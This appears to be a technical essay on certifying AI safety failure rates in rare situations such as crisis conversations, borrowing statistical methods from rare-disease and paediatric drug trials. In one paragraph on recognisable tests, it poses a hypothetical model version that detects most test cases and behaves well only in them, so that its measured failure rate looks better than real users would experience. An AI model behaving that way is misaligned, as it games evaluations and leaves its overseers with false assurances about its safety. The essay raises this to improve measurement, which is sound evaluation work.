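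Weber and colleagues point out that paediatric extrapolation cannot meet Pocock's conditions, so it needs further assumptions. Wang, Mercier and colleagues found 218 statistical methods for the task, 184 of them Bayesian (*Statistical methods for extrapolation from one population to another*, 2026). They note that developers often extrapolate when the similarity between the populations is incomplete or uncertain.

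### FDA's process for very rare diseases

In September 2025, the FDA announced a process for very rare diseases, described in its *CDER/CBER Rare Disease Evidence Principles (RDEP)*. It covers diseases that generally affect fewer than 1,000 people in the United States, rapidly cause serious disability or death, and have no adequate treatment. An inborn genetic defect must be the main cause, and the drug must correct the defect or replace the missing protein.

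For these drugs, the FDA expects that one adequate and well-controlled study, which may be single-arm, can generally establish effectiveness if strong confirmatory evidence supports it. That evidence could be a measured effect on the underlying disease process, or results from a relevant laboratory or animal model. The legal standard for approval has not changed, and the FDA may require more data after approval. An adviser to the National Organization for Rare Disorders dismissed the process as a restatement of existing practice, according to BioSpace's *‘All Wrapper, No Gift’*.

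The FDA's February 2026 draft guidance, *Considerations for the use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework*, covers treatments tailored to specific genetic conditions. Becaris Publishing's *FDA Proposes Plausible Mechanism Framework* reports that the FDA recommends observing patients before treatment to establish a baseline. For some gene-editing products, strong evidence about how the treatment works could support adding variants beyond those first studied. ISPE (2026), a society for research on the effects of medicines, commented that the draft assumes that good data on untreated patients exist.

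### What is scarce in AI testing

Testers of a language model can do many things that trial investigators cannot.

| | Rare-disease trial | Test of a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating a case | Treatment may change the patient, so repeats need a stable disease and a drug that wears off | Every run can restart from the same saved conversation |
| Comparing old and new | Only some patients can try both treatments | Both versions can answer the same cases |
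| Control group | May have to come from old records | The old version, tested at the same time with the same scoring |
| Hardest thing to obtain | Patients | Distinct, realistic situations and reliable scoring |

Rerunning the old version of an AI on the same cases, with the same scoring, avoids most of the problems that Pocock's conditions address. Earlier runs also don't affect later ones, unless an agent keeps its memory or files between runs. AI testers can therefore run many trials, but they still have few distinct situations to test, and repeated runs are a poor substitute for more situations.

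### Forty cases, each run 100 times

Suppose a developer draws 40 distinct conversations at random from the target situation and runs each one 100 times with the old version and 100 times with the new one.

| Number of conversations | Old version: failures per 100 runs | New version: failures per 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 50 | 20 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 |
| **All 40: failure rate** | **15%** | **9%** |

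The new version fails in 360 of its 4,000 runs. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate would be 8.1 to 9.9%. But all the failures come from ten conversations, and another random set of 40 might have contained five such conversations, or 15. The uncertainty has two parts:

variance of the average = (variance between cases ÷ number of cases) + (variance within cases ÷ total runs)

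More runs per case shrink only the second part. Treating each conversation's failure rate as one observation gives a standard error of 3.6 percentage points and an interval of roughly 2 to 16%. The 4,000 runs are about as precise as 64 independent tests. Running each conversation only once would have given a standard error of about 4.5 points, so the other 3,960 runs reduced it by only a fifth.

Testing both versions on the same 40 conversations helps much more. The failure rate falls by 30 points in eight conversations and stays the same in the other 32. The average reduction is 6 points, with an interval of roughly 2 to 10, so the new version is clearly better. If the developer had tested each version on its own set of 40 conversations with the same spread of results, the interval would run from 5 points worse to 17 points better. Matching the precision of the paired test would take about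 nine times as many conversations.

The two conversations in which both versions always fail don't affect the measured improvement, but they contribute 5 percentage points of the new version's 9% failure rate. In the target population, the share of such conversations could be anywhere from 0.6% to 17%. Pairing removes this uncertainty from the comparison, but a certificate still has to allow for it.

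If the new version had passed all 4,000 runs, an analyst who treated the runs as independent would put the upper bound on its failure rate at 0.075%. The valid bound is 7.2%, the same as if each conversation had been run once and passed, because repeating the same conversations cannot reveal failures in situations that the sample missed. Repeats do help to rule out failures that occur occasionally in every conversation. A model that fails in 2% of runs of every conversation has a 45% chance of passing one run of each of the 40 conversations, but almost no chance of passing all 4,000 runs.

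### Changing models and recognisable tests

Human biology changes slowly, so old patient records may still show how an untreated disease progresses. AI models change much faster. OpenAI's October 2025 estimates of improvement used a baseline version only seven weeks old. A drug also remains the same molecule after approval, whereas an update made for another purpose can change how a model behaves in the target situation. Applying one version's test results to the next therefore requires a transport assumption, which is the assumption that the results carry over.

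A developer with fewer than the 299 distinct situations needed for a 1% limit may want to extrapolate, for example from conversations about suicide to conversations about psychosis. By analogy with E11A, the developer would have to show that the model fails for similar reasons in both kinds of conversation and that the change works similarly in both. The FDA's process for very rare diseases relies on a known genetic cause and a drug that acts on it. Developers who train a model on better answers rarely know as precisely why it failed or what the training changed.

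Paired testing can also mislead if one version of a model recognises tests more often than the other. Patients in a blinded trial usually know that they are in a trial, but they don't know which treatment they are receiving, so their expectations affect both groups alike. Suppose that two versions of a model both fail in 15% of real conversations. The old version never recognises a test, while the new one recognises 60% of test cases and always behaves well in those. The new version's measured failure rate is then 6%, an apparent improvement of 9 points, even though real users would see no change. More runs, or more test cases of the same kind, would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

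## Hierarchical priors and partial pooling

A developer with 12 cases of the target situation may have hundreds of cases of related situations. A *hierarchical model* analyses all the situations together. It estimates how much the true failure rate varies between situations, and that estimate determines how far each situation's result should be pulled towards the others.

### Exchangeable, similar and identical groups

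Suppose a developer tests a model on five kinds of crisis conversation. The failure rates are *exchangeable* if, before seeing any results, the developer has no reason to expect one kind to have a higher or lower rate than another. The formal definition in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* (Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter, 2009) is that the joint probability distribution for the groups stays the same however they are relabelled.

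Exchangeable rates can differ widely. They could be 1%, 3% and 20%, as long as the developer could not have said beforehand which kind would have the 20%. The *between-group spread*, τ (tau), measures how much the rates differ. If τ is zero, they are identical. Some writers on drug trials use "exchangeable" more strictly. *How to Add Baskets to an Ongoing Basket Trial with Information Borrowing* (Daniells, Mozgunov and colleagues, 2024) describes patients as exchangeable if moving them between groups would not change the overall estimate of the drug's effect, which is nearly the same as being identical.

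Exchangeability depends on what the developer knows. If the new training examples covered four of the five kinds of conversation, the fifth probably has a higher failure rate, so the five are not exchangeable. The developer can add a term for training coverage to the model and treat only the remaining differences as exchangeable, which Higgins and colleagues call partial exchangeability. But if only one kind was left out, the developer has to estimate the size of that term from that kind's own few cases.

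A kind of conversation that is rare in use is probably rare in training data too, which is a reason to expect worse answers in the group with the least evidence.

### The weight on the group mean

With *no pooling*, the analyst estimates each group's rate from its own cases alone, which is imprecise for small groups. With *full pooling*, the analyst treats all the cases as one population, which gives a precise estimate but a misleading one for any group whose rate differs from the overall rate. *Partial pooling* lies between the two, and τ determines how close it is to each.

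Statisticians usually apply the model to the log-odds of failure, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), because a normal distribution fits these better than it fits the rates themselves. The two-level normal model is

*y* ~ N(θ, *s*²) and θ ~ N(μ, τ²)

Here *y* is the log-odds measured in one group, *s* is the standard error of that measurement, θ is the group's true log-odds and μ is the mean across groups. If μ and τ are known, there are two independent sources of information about θ: the group's own result, with variance *s*², and the group mean, with variance τ². The best combination weights each by one over its variance:

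estimate of θ = (*y*/*s*² + μ/τ²) / (1/*s*² + 1/τ²)

Multiplying top and bottom by *s*²τ² gives

estimate of θ = [τ²/(*s*² + τ²)] × *y* + [*s*²/(*s*² + τ²)] × μ

The weight on the group mean is therefore *s*²/(*s*² + τ²). This pull towards the mean is called *shrinkage*, and it is strong when the group's own result is imprecise or when the groups are known to be alike.

One failure in ten cases gives an *s* of about 1. If the average rate across groups is 2%, the estimate for that group depends heavily on τ:

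| τ | Weight on the group mean | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.92 | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 2.8% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 4.5% |
| 1.5 | 0.31 | 6.2% |

The spread also limits how much the other groups can contribute. *On weakly informative prior distributions for the heterogeneity parameter* (Röver, Bender and colleagues, 2020) gives a formula for this limit. When failures are rare, *s*² is roughly one divided by the number of failures, so even a perfectly known group mean is worth only about 1/τ² failures. At a failure rate of 2%, that is about 200 cases if τ is 0.5 and 50 if τ is 1, however many source cases the developer collects.

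### Five kinds of crisis conversation

Suppose the developer sees 8 failures in 400 conversations about suicidal thoughts, 6 in 300 about self-harm, 5 in 250 with signs of mania and 4 in 200 about eating disorders. All four rates are 2%. In the rarest kind of conversation, with users who have psychosis after giving birth, the developer sees 0 failures in 12.

The formula above does not work for the rarest kind, because the log-odds of zero failures are minus infinity. The usual solution is to keep the normal distribution for the true log-odds but calculate the probability of each count exactly. A system with a 2% failure rate has a 78% chance of passing all 12 tests, so passing them all is consistent with the other groups but adds little information.

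The analyst also needs a prior for τ. A common choice is the *half-normal* distribution, the positive half of a bell curve centred on zero. *Bayesian random-effects meta-analysis using the bayesmeta R package* (2017) cites a suggestion to use a scale of 0.5 or 1.0 routinely for comparisons of odds. According to Röver and colleagues, a scale of 0.5 implies that 95% of groups have odds between a third and three times the average. With a scale of 1.0, the range is from a ninth to nine times the average.

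The table gives approximate upper limits for the failure rate in the rarest kind of conversation, with a flat prior for μ. The last two columns assume instead that all 1,150 other cases, with the same 23 failures, came from a single kind.

| Analysis | Four other kinds: 95% limit | Four other kinds: 99% limit | One other kind: 95% limit | One other kind: 99% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pooling | 22% | 32% | 22% | 32% |
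| Partial pooling, scale 1.0 | 3.4% | 5.4% | 5.4% | 10% |
| Partial pooling, scale 0.5 | 3.2% | 4.6% | 4.3% | 7.5% |
| Full pooling | 2.8% | 3.2% | 2.8% | 3.2% |

Partial pooling with four other kinds cuts the 95% limit from 22% to just over 3%. The 12 target cases contribute almost nothing to this reduction, since without them the limit under the narrower prior would have been about 3.5% instead of 3.2%. Nearly all the confidence comes from judging that the rarest kind is exchangeable with the others.

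The choice of prior for τ matters more when the required confidence is higher or there are fewer groups. With four other kinds, a certificate for a 5% limit passes under both priors at 95% confidence, but only under the narrower prior at 99%. With one other kind, even the 95% certificate depends on the prior.

If the rarest kind really failed in 10% of cases, it would still have a 28% chance of passing all 12 tests, and the developer would then calculate the same limits.

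### Too few groups to measure the spread

Evidence about τ comes from differences between groups, so a developer learns more about it by testing more groups than by testing more cases in each. In the example, the four observed rates are identical and the best single estimate of τ is zero, but the chance that τ exceeds 0.5 is still about 9% under the narrower prior and 18% under the wider one. At a τ of 0.5, the odds of failure in two randomly chosen groups typically differ by a factor of 1.6.

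Real medical data can be even less informative. *Predictive distributions for between-study heterogeneity and simple methods for their application* describes four trials of blood-thinning treatments. The estimate of τ² was 0.59, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.005 to 30. Across that interval, the weight on the group mean for a group with an *s* of 1 ranges from 3% to more than 99%.

Choosing a prior that looks neutral does not avoid the problem. Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, shows that results can depend strongly on an arbitrary constant in the inverse-gamma, a popular "noninformative" prior. A uniform prior on τ avoids this, but produces no shrinkage when there are only one or two groups. For a small number of groups, Gelman recommends the half-*t* family, which resembles the half-normal but puts more probability on large values.

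The half-normal scales in the example also come from medicine, where the suggestion of 0.5 or 1.0 was for odds ratios. These compare two treatments within the same trial, so anything that affects both equally cancels out. This doesn't happen when an analyst compares failure rates directly, so the rates may vary more. Daniells and colleagues report that other statisticians suggested a scale of 1.0 for response rates to one drug across several diseases, which is a closer precedent. It favours the wider prior for AI failure rates, though neither scale is based on AI data.

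Another option is to borrow only the spread, τ. Walker, Phillips and Dias (2023), in *Comparison of Bayesian methods for incorporating adult clinical trial data*, analysed trials of an anti-sickness drug for chemotherapy patients, 12 in adults and four in children. In the children's trials alone, the risk of vomiting was 0.75 times that of the control group, with a 95% interval from 0.47 to 1.10, so they did not establish a benefit. The estimate of τ from those four trials ranged from 0.01 to 1.14. When Walker and colleagues assumed the same τ for adults and children but estimated the drug's effect separately, the children's interval narrowed to between 0.66 and 0.86. Pooling all the trials moved the estimate to 0.70, close to the adult result of 0.67. A developer could similarly estimate τ from many kinds of conversation outside the target situation, assuming that failure rates vary as much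 among crises as they do elsewhere.

If there are only two groups, experts can set the amount of borrowing directly. Turner, Turkova and colleagues did this in *Borrowing information across patient subgroups in clinical trials* (2022) for an HIV trial with 707 older children and 85 younger ones. They asked 13 children's HIV doctors how much weight the older children's data should have in the analysis of the younger ones. The median answer was 78%, compared with about 90% if every child counted equally. Using the median weight raised the trial's chance of ruling out a 10-point difference between treatments in the younger children from 20% to 84%. The doctors answered before seeing the older children's results, so they could not choose a weight to suit those results. For AI systems, experts have much less experience of how well results carry over from one situation to another.

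### Basket trials

A *basket trial* tests one drug on patients who have different diseases but share a feature that the drug targets, usually a genetic mutation. Each disease forms a basket. The VE-BASKET trial gave the drug vemurafenib to 122 patients with various cancers that carried the same mutation. As Daniells and colleagues describe, the plan was for 13 patients per basket. A response rate of 15% would mean the drug was inactive, and the target was 45%.

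Responses differed between baskets despite the shared mutation. *Analyzing Basket Trials under Multisource Exchangeability Assumptions* (2019) reanalysed the trial by calculating, for each pair of baskets, the probability that the drug worked equally well in both. This probability was 94% for lung cancer and a basket of two rare blood-cell disorders, but only 0.2% for lung cancer and colorectal cancer.

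Chu and Yuan (2018), in *A Bayesian basket trial design using a calibrated Bayesian hierarchical model*, simulated trials with four baskets of up to 30 patients. A response rate of 20% meant the drug did not work. They set each method's approval threshold so that a drug that worked in no basket had a 10% chance of approval in each. The table also includes their calibrated method.

| True response rates | Outcome | Separate analyses | Hierarchical model | Calibrated model |
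|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% in all four | Correct approval, per basket | 72% | 97% | 81% |
| 45% in three, 20% in one | False approval of the one | 10% | 55% | 12% |
| 30% in three, 20% in one | False approval of the one | 10% | 52% | 20% |
| 35% in one, 20% in three | Correct approval of the one | 72% | 57% | 69% |
| 35% in one, 20% in three | False approval, per other basket | 11% or less | 26% | 13% |

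When the drug worked in every basket, the hierarchical model was much better than separate analyses. When the drug worked in three baskets but not the fourth, using the model led to approval in the fourth more than half the time. Borrowing information across baskets could also hide a real benefit when only one basket responded, because the other three pulled its estimate down.

The second row is closest to the developer's problem. A change that works well in three kinds of conversation can look safe in a fourth where it does not work well.

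The hierarchical model in these simulations used an inverse-gamma prior, the type that Gelman warns against, but with a half-normal prior the false approval rate in the second row was still 49%. The underlying problem, which Freidlin and Korn raised in 2013 and Chu and Yuan summarise, is that data from ten or fewer groups contain too little information to show whether borrowing is appropriate. In Chu and Yuan's own simulations, the model borrowed heavily both when all four baskets responded and when one did not, because its estimate of τ² stayed below 1.

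Their solution is to stop estimating τ as an unknown. They calculate *T*, a standard chi-squared measure of how much the observed response rates differ, and set

τ² = exp(−5.98 + 6.83 ln *T*)

They chose the two constants by simulation before the trial, which also prevents investigators from adjusting the borrowing to get the result they want. As *T* rises from 2.4 to 4.6, τ² rises from 1 to 80 and borrowing almost stops. This removes most of the false approvals but also most of the benefit, since correct approvals when all baskets respond fall from 97% to 81%. The method can still miss smaller differences between baskets, as the 20% in the third row shows.

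The method also needs enough outcomes in each basket to detect differences between baskets. With 12 crisis conversations, the expected number of failures is 0.24 if the true failure rate is 2% and 1.2 if it is 10%. Zero failures is likely in the first case and quite possible in the second, so *T* would often be the same in both.

### Letting a group opt out

An *exchangeable-or-not* model, known as EXNEX, allows for the possibility that a group does not belong with the others. Daniells and colleagues set out the version that Neuenschwander and colleagues proposed in 2016:

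- with probability π, θ ~ N(μ, τ²), and the group borrows from the others
- with probability 1 − π, θ ~ N(*m*, *v*), and the group has its own prior and borrows nothing

There is seldom any evidence about π before a trial, so the usual suggestion is to set it to 0.5. The results then update this probability according to how well each alternative predicted them. Robust mixture priors apply the same idea to a single source of evidence.

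In the crisis example, suppose that π is 0.5 and that a group that opts out is equally likely to have any failure rate from 0 to 100%. The chance of 12 clean cases is 78% if the rarest kind is exchangeable with the others, but 1 in 13, or 8%, if it opts out. The clean record therefore raises the probability of exchangeability from 50% to 91%. With the narrower prior for τ, allowing for the chance that the group opts out raises the 95% limit on the failure rate from 3.2% to 5.3%, and the 99% limit from 4.6% to about 16%. The remaining 9% chance that the group is different has little effect on the 95% limit but largely determines the 99% limit.

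The 91% is easy to overrate. The 12 clean cases strongly favour exchangeability because the alternative spread its probability over very high failure rates, which those cases easily rule out. If the alternative had been a failure rate of exactly 10%, the probability of exchangeability would have risen only to 74%.

The opt-out prior can also add confidence that the data don't support. Neuenschwander and colleagues suggested one centred on a plausible guess ρ, with variance 1/ρ + 1/(1 − ρ). This works well for response rates of 20 or 30%. For a failure rate of 2%, the variance is 51, which puts a quarter of the probability above a failure rate of 70% and another quarter below about 1 in 6,000. Twelve cases without a failure rule out the high rates but not the very low ones, so the 99% limit in the example falls from 16% to about 8%, although the prior was meant to be uninformative. A developer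 certifying a low failure rate should choose an opt-out prior that doesn't favour tiny rates.

Simulations generally support models that can exempt a group from pooling. *Robust Bayesian hierarchical models for basket trials enabling joint evaluation of toxicity* (2025) tested such models on trials that measured both benefit and harm, and found them more robust than either the plain hierarchical model or separate analyses. But Sauer, Ritz and Kieser prove in *How to optimize dynamic borrowing in basket trials* (2026) that in general no basket design can have the highest power in every scenario while controlling false approvals. They tuned one borrowing method for trials with 3 to 20 groups, and the best amount of borrowing between groups depended on the number of groups, the number of patients and which scenarios the designers considered important. For trials with many groups and many patients,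 the best choice was often not to borrow.

Sauer and colleagues recommend analysing each group separately in trials that must limit false approvals in every group. A certificate for a target situation makes a similar claim, but about a single group. The developer in the example could follow their advice and report a limit of 22%. Alternatively, the developer could report a much lower limit and state the probability it gave to the rarest kind of crisis being like the others, which is chosen largely by judgement.

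## Discounting evidence from a related population

A hierarchical model estimates how alike several groups are. A developer with only one related group cannot do this, because a single result contains no information about how much results vary. *Meta-analytic-predictive priors based on a single study* (Röver and Friede, 2025) shows that the estimate of the between-group spread, τ, then stays the same as its prior. The developer has to decide in some other way how far to *discount* the source, meaning how much less a source case should count than a target case.

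Suppose a model has handled 1,000 conversations about suicidal thoughts and 20 conversations with users who show signs of psychosis, all without a failure. The first group is the source and the second is the target. The developer wants to certify that the failure rate in the target is below 1%.

### The power prior

The *power prior* counts each source case as a fraction of a target case. If θ is the failure rate and *a* is a discount weight between 0 and 1, then

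prior for θ ∝ (likelihood of the source data at θ)ᵃ × starting prior

The weight *a* ranges from 0, which ignores the source, to 1, which counts every source case in full. The likelihood of 1,000 clean cases is (1 − θ)¹⁰⁰⁰. Raising it to the power *a* gives the likelihood of 1,000*a* clean cases, so the borrowed evidence is worth 1,000*a* target cases. This number is its *effective sample size*. *From priors to performance* (Chen, Santos and colleagues, 2026) gives the same product of weight and source size as an approximation for power priors in general.

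From a uniform starting prior, *n* clean target cases give

95% upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/(1,000*a* + *n* + 1))

| Discount weight | Effective sample size | Bound with no target cases | Bound after 20 clean target cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 95% | 13.3% |
| 0.1 | 100 | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| 0.5 | 500 | 0.60% | 0.57% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.29% |

The first bound is slightly below the 14% that the exact zero-failure method gives for 20 cases, because a uniform prior acts like one extra case without a failure.

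The certificate for a 1% limit passes if the weight is at least 0.28. With a weight of 0.5, it would have passed before the developer tested any target conversations. The FDA warns of this problem in its January 2026 draft guidance on Bayesian methods, excerpted in *LEADER 3D*, its case study for developers of rare-disease drugs. If a children's trial borrowed adult results without discounting them, the adult results would often meet the criteria for success on their own, whatever the results in children. The FDA says it will often be more reasonable to centre the prior on a benefit similar to the one in adults but make the prior more uncertain.

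The power prior adds uncertainty by treating the source sample as if it were smaller, while still assuming that the source and target have the same failure rate. If the model fails in 5% of conversations about psychosis but at a different rate in the source, a weight of 0.5 makes 1,000 misleading cases count as 500 without correcting for the difference.

### The commensurate prior

The *commensurate prior* allows the two rates to differ. On the log-odds scale,

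target value ~ N(source value, 1/κ)

κ (kappa) measures how close the source and target are likely to be. If the source estimate is *y* with standard error *s*, the prior for the target is N(*y*, *s*² + 1/κ). The 1/κ term stays the same however large the source sample is.

With one source, this is the hierarchical model in another form. Source and target each vary around a common mean with variance τ², so the difference between them has variance 2τ², which takes the place of 1/κ. Röver and Friede also give the power-prior weight that would have the same effect:

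*a* = 1 / (1 + 2τ²/*s*²)

The equivalent weight falls as the source estimate becomes more precise, because additional source cases don't show how much the target population differs from the source population.

Röver and Friede apply the model to a randomised trial of the drug ramipril in 20 children with Alport syndrome, a rare inherited disease. The drug appeared to halve the rate of disease progression, with a ratio of 0.51, but the 95% interval ran from 0.12 to 2.20. Observational data on 70 patients gave a similar ratio, 0.53. With a half-normal prior for τ at a scale of 0.5, those 70 patients counted as about 26. They would have counted as 46 if the scale were halved and 13 if it were doubled. Borrowing from the observational data narrowed the trial's interval to between 0.19 and 1.39, which still includes 1, the value for no benefit.

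In the crisis example, the developer has to use the exact counts, as in the hierarchical model. If the standard deviation of the difference in log-odds is 1, the odds of failure typically differ by a factor of up to 2.7, and the upper bound on the target rate is about 0.57%. If the standard deviation is 2, the odds typically differ by a factor of up to 7.4, the bound is about 1.2%, and the certificate fails.

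We cannot tell from the 20 target cases which of these is right, because all 20 would probably be clean under any of them. The chance of that is 98% if the two rates are identical, 97% if the standard deviation is 1, and 93% if it is 2.

### The robust mixture prior

A *robust mixture prior*, the single-source version of the exchangeable-or-not model, combines a prior based on the source with a vague one that ignores it:

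prior = *w* × (source prior) + (1 − *w*) × (vague prior)

Best, Price and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing efficacy in important subgroups in confirmatory trials*, interpret *w* as the probability, before seeing the target data, that the source is relevant. The target data then update it:

*w** = *w* × *f*(source) / [*w* × *f*(source) + (1 − *w*) × *f*(vague)]

Each *f* is the probability of the observed target results under that part of the prior. If the target data don't match what the borrowed evidence predicts (a *prior-data conflict*), *w** falls and the analysis relies mainly on the target data.

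Suppose the developer puts a weight of 0.8 on a Beta(1, 1000) prior, which is almost exactly what 1,000 clean source cases justify, and 0.2 on a uniform prior. The source prior gives 20 clean cases a probability of 1,000/1,020, or 98%. The uniform prior gives them 1/21, or 4.8%. The updated weight is therefore

*w** = (0.8 × 0.980) / (0.8 × 0.980 + 0.2 × 0.048) = 0.99

The probability that the target rate is below 1% rises from 80% to 99%. Twenty conversations appear to have confirmed that the source is relevant.

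### Why a clean record cannot reveal a conflict

A model that fails in 1% of target conversations has an 82% chance of passing all 20, which would leave the developer with the same 99%. The chance of passing is 67% at a true failure rate of 2%, and 36% at 5%.

As in the exchangeable-or-not example, the updated weight is high mainly because the alternative is so easy to rule out. The 20 clean cases favour the source prior over the uniform one by 21 to 1, but over a rate of exactly 1% by only 1.2 to 1. A more realistic alternative would be that the target rate could lie anywhere between 0 and 10%. Replacing the uniform prior with this one, and keeping the starting weight of 0.8, gives an updated weight of 0.90 and a 92% probability that the rate is below 1%. The certificate would then fail at 95% confidence, so the uniform prior leads to the more confident conclusion even though it looks more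 cautious.

Failures in the target data do lower the mixture's weight on the source. One failure in 20 lowers it from 0.8 to 0.62, and two lower it to 0.03. But if the true failure rate is 5%, the chance of seeing two or more failures in 20 is only 26%. When failures are rare, there are usually too few to cause much discounting. A target record with no failures agrees best with a clean source, so it can only raise the weight, whatever the true rate.

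Other adaptive methods have the same difficulty. Of the 184 Bayesian extrapolation methods Wang and colleagues found, 164 adjust the amount of borrowing to how well the two sets of data agree. One is the *normalised power prior*, which treats the discount weight *a* as unknown and estimates it. If every weight from 0 to 1 is equally plausible beforehand, 20 clean cases raise the average weight from 0.50 to 0.52, and the upper bound is about 1.2%. This method at least doesn't put much more weight on the source, but the clean cases provide almost no information about whether the source is relevant. A simpler method, *test-then-pool*, checks for a statistically significant difference and merges the two groups if there is none. Two clean records don't differ, so it would merge them in full and give a bound of 0.29%.

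More target cases would help test the source prior, but by the time there were enough, borrowing would be unnecessary. Favouring the source prior by 20 to 1 over a target rate of exactly 1% takes about 330 clean cases, while 299 would be enough for the certificate without borrowing. *Comparison of Bayesian Methods for Extrapolation of Treatment Effects* (Fauvel, Tanniou and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in simulated drug trials, where conflict with the source became detectable only once the target data were informative enough for borrowing to matter least.

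### Limiting the effective sample size

Since the data may not limit the borrowing, a regulator can cap it in advance. *Pharmacometrics-Enhanced Bayesian Borrowing for Pediatric Extrapolation* (Sailer, Neubacher and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial of two diabetes drugs in 157 children and adolescents, with about 52 in each group. Clinical experts were willing to let the earlier evidence, most of it from adults, count for up to 100 patients per group. After feedback from the FDA, the investigators limited the whole prior to the size of the trial's groups. They gave the earlier evidence a weight of 0.65, which made the prior equivalent to about 51 patients per group. For one of the drugs, this raised the chance of a positive result from 40% to 79% if the drug worked as expected, but also gave it a 19% chance of a positive result if it did not work at all.

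Under the same cap, the developer's 1,000 source conversations could count as no more than 20. The upper bound on the target rate would be about 7%, which is half what it would be without borrowing but still far above the 1% limit.

A cap on borrowing works only if the borrowing is measured well. For a simple beta prior, the effective sample size is the sum of its two parameters, which is 1,001 for Beta(1, 1000). For a mixture, statisticians have several definitions that can disagree widely. One uses the sum of the parameters of the beta distribution with the same mean and variance as the mixture. By this definition, the 0.8 and 0.2 mixture in the example has an effective sample size of 0.6, less than that of a uniform prior, because its small vague part accounts for nearly all the variance. Yet after 20 clean target cases it gives a 95% upper bound of 0.32%, which would take about 940 clean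 cases without borrowing. A developer could therefore meet a cap of 20 by this definition and still borrow the equivalent of more than 900 cases. It is safer to calculate how the bound changes when the source is left out.

### The belimumab trial in children

In April 2019, the FDA approved intravenous belimumab as the first treatment specifically for children with lupus, a disease in which the immune system attacks the body's own tissues. Lupus is rare in children. *Safety and efficacy of intravenous belimumab in children with systemic lupus erythematosus* (Brunner, Abud-Mendoza and colleagues, 2020) reports that 29 centres in ten countries needed more than four years to recruit 93 patients.

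After a year, 52.8% of the children on belimumab had responded, against 43.6% on placebo. The odds of responding were 1.49 times as high with the drug, but the 95% interval ran from 0.64 to 3.46. The investigators had not planned a formal test because they knew the trial would be too small for one. If we treat every possible effect as equally plausible beforehand, this result gives about an 82% probability that the drug helps children.

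The evidence in adults was much stronger. Two trials had compared the same dose with placebo in 1,125 patients. Response rates were 43% on the drug and 34% on placebo in one trial, and 58% and 44% in the other. The combined odds ratio was 1.62 (interval 1.27 to 2.05).

At the FDA's request, the manufacturer combined the two sources using a robust mixture prior, a weighted mix of the adult result and a sceptical prior centred on no effect. The sceptical prior was worth only a very small number of patients. The analysts ran a *tipping-point analysis*, which repeats the calculation for every weight on the adult result from 0 to 1 and finds the lowest at which the conclusion holds. Pottackal, Travis and colleagues (2019), in *Application of Bayesian Statistics to Support Approval of Intravenous Belimumab in Children*, report that the probability of a benefit reached 97.5%, the usual standard,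 once that weight was at least 0.55. The FDA's reviewers judged a weight of 0.55 reasonable.

Most of their reasons came from outside the calculation. The disease takes a similar course in adults and children, and the trials had similar entry criteria and the same main outcome. Blood levels of the drug were also similar. Some of the children's other results were stronger than the main one. For example, 17% of those on belimumab had a severe flare during the year, against 35% on placebo.

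The children's result was a weak test of whether the adult evidence applied. If the drug had no effect in children, the true value would be only about 1.1 standard errors of the children's estimate from the adult result, a difference that such a small trial would often miss. A drug with no effect would have produced a result at least as good as the observed one about 18% of the time. Even so, the updated weight at the tipping point must have been about 0.86, because the remaining doubt had to shrink from 18% to 2.5%. As in the crisis example, a result that was merely compatible with the source considerably increased trust in it.

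The analysis was also done after the results were known, so the reviewers could see how much trust the conclusion required while judging whether that much was reasonable. Pottackal and colleagues suggest the approach would be especially helpful if specified in advance, and the FDA now tells developers to plan such analyses before seeing the data.

A tipping point shows how much trust in the related population's evidence a conclusion requires, which a single posterior probability does not. Best and colleagues recommend it for analyses planned after a trial and apply it to an asthma drug tested in 551 adults and 25 adolescents. The drug cut attacks by half in adults and by a third in adolescents. With so few adolescents, Best and colleagues' formulas give a tipping point of about 0.70.

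In the crisis example, the tipping point for a 1% limit at 95% confidence is 0.42. A developer could report that the certificate holds for anyone who gives the source at least a 42% chance of being relevant, but this figure depends on using a uniform distribution as the vague prior. If the vague prior instead restricts the rate to between 0 and 10%, the tipping point rises to 0.86. For rare failures, a tipping-point analysis therefore has to vary the vague prior as well as the weight.

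### How the methods compare in simulations

Fauvel and colleagues compared 14 methods, in 56 versions, on simulated trials modelled on six real drugs, including belimumab. For most of the drugs, the source was a trial in adults and the target a trial in children. For each version, they calculated the average squared difference between its estimates and the true effect in the target, then compared this error with that of an analysis that ignored the source. The project was funded under a contract with the European Medicines Agency.

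The table gives typical results for some of the methods. An error below 1 means borrowing helped. The last column shows how often a 95% interval contained the true effect when the treatment did not work in the target population.

| Method | Error if the target effect equals the source estimate | Error if it is half as large | Error if there is no effect | Interval correct if there is no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
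| No borrowing | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 95% |
| Full pooling | 0.08 | 0.72 | 2.66 | 4% |
| Power prior, fixed weight | 0.20 | 0.66 | 1.78 | 55% |
| Robust mixture prior | 0.27 | 0.76 | 1.35 | 88% |
| Test-then-pool | 0.59 | 1.03 | 1.29 | 78% |
| Commensurate prior | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 94% |

Every method helped when the source estimate was close to the true effect in the target population, but the methods that helped most also did the most damage when it was far off. For most methods, borrowing reduced error only if that effect was within about one and a half standard errors of the source estimate. Fauvel and colleagues note that the target trial can hardly detect a difference that small. Borrowing also made positive results more likely whether or not the treatment worked. It rarely increased power more than negligibly over an analysis without borrowing that had the same false-positive rate.

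The commensurate prior had the best balance, chiefly because it borrowed little. In simulations based on a botox trial with 117 patients per group, when the two effects were equal, the source added as much information as 22 to 24 patients per group under the commensurate prior, compared with 134 under the robust mixture. The commensurate prior's good performance also depended on the prior for κ. When that prior was very vague, the error could reach about 2.5 times that of an analysis without borrowing.

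At the same false positive rate, a power prior with a fixed weight estimated effects more accurately than most methods that adjusted the weight to the data, and test-then-pool did especially badly. A fixed weight offers no protection if the source is misleading, but readers can see how much the analyst chose to borrow.

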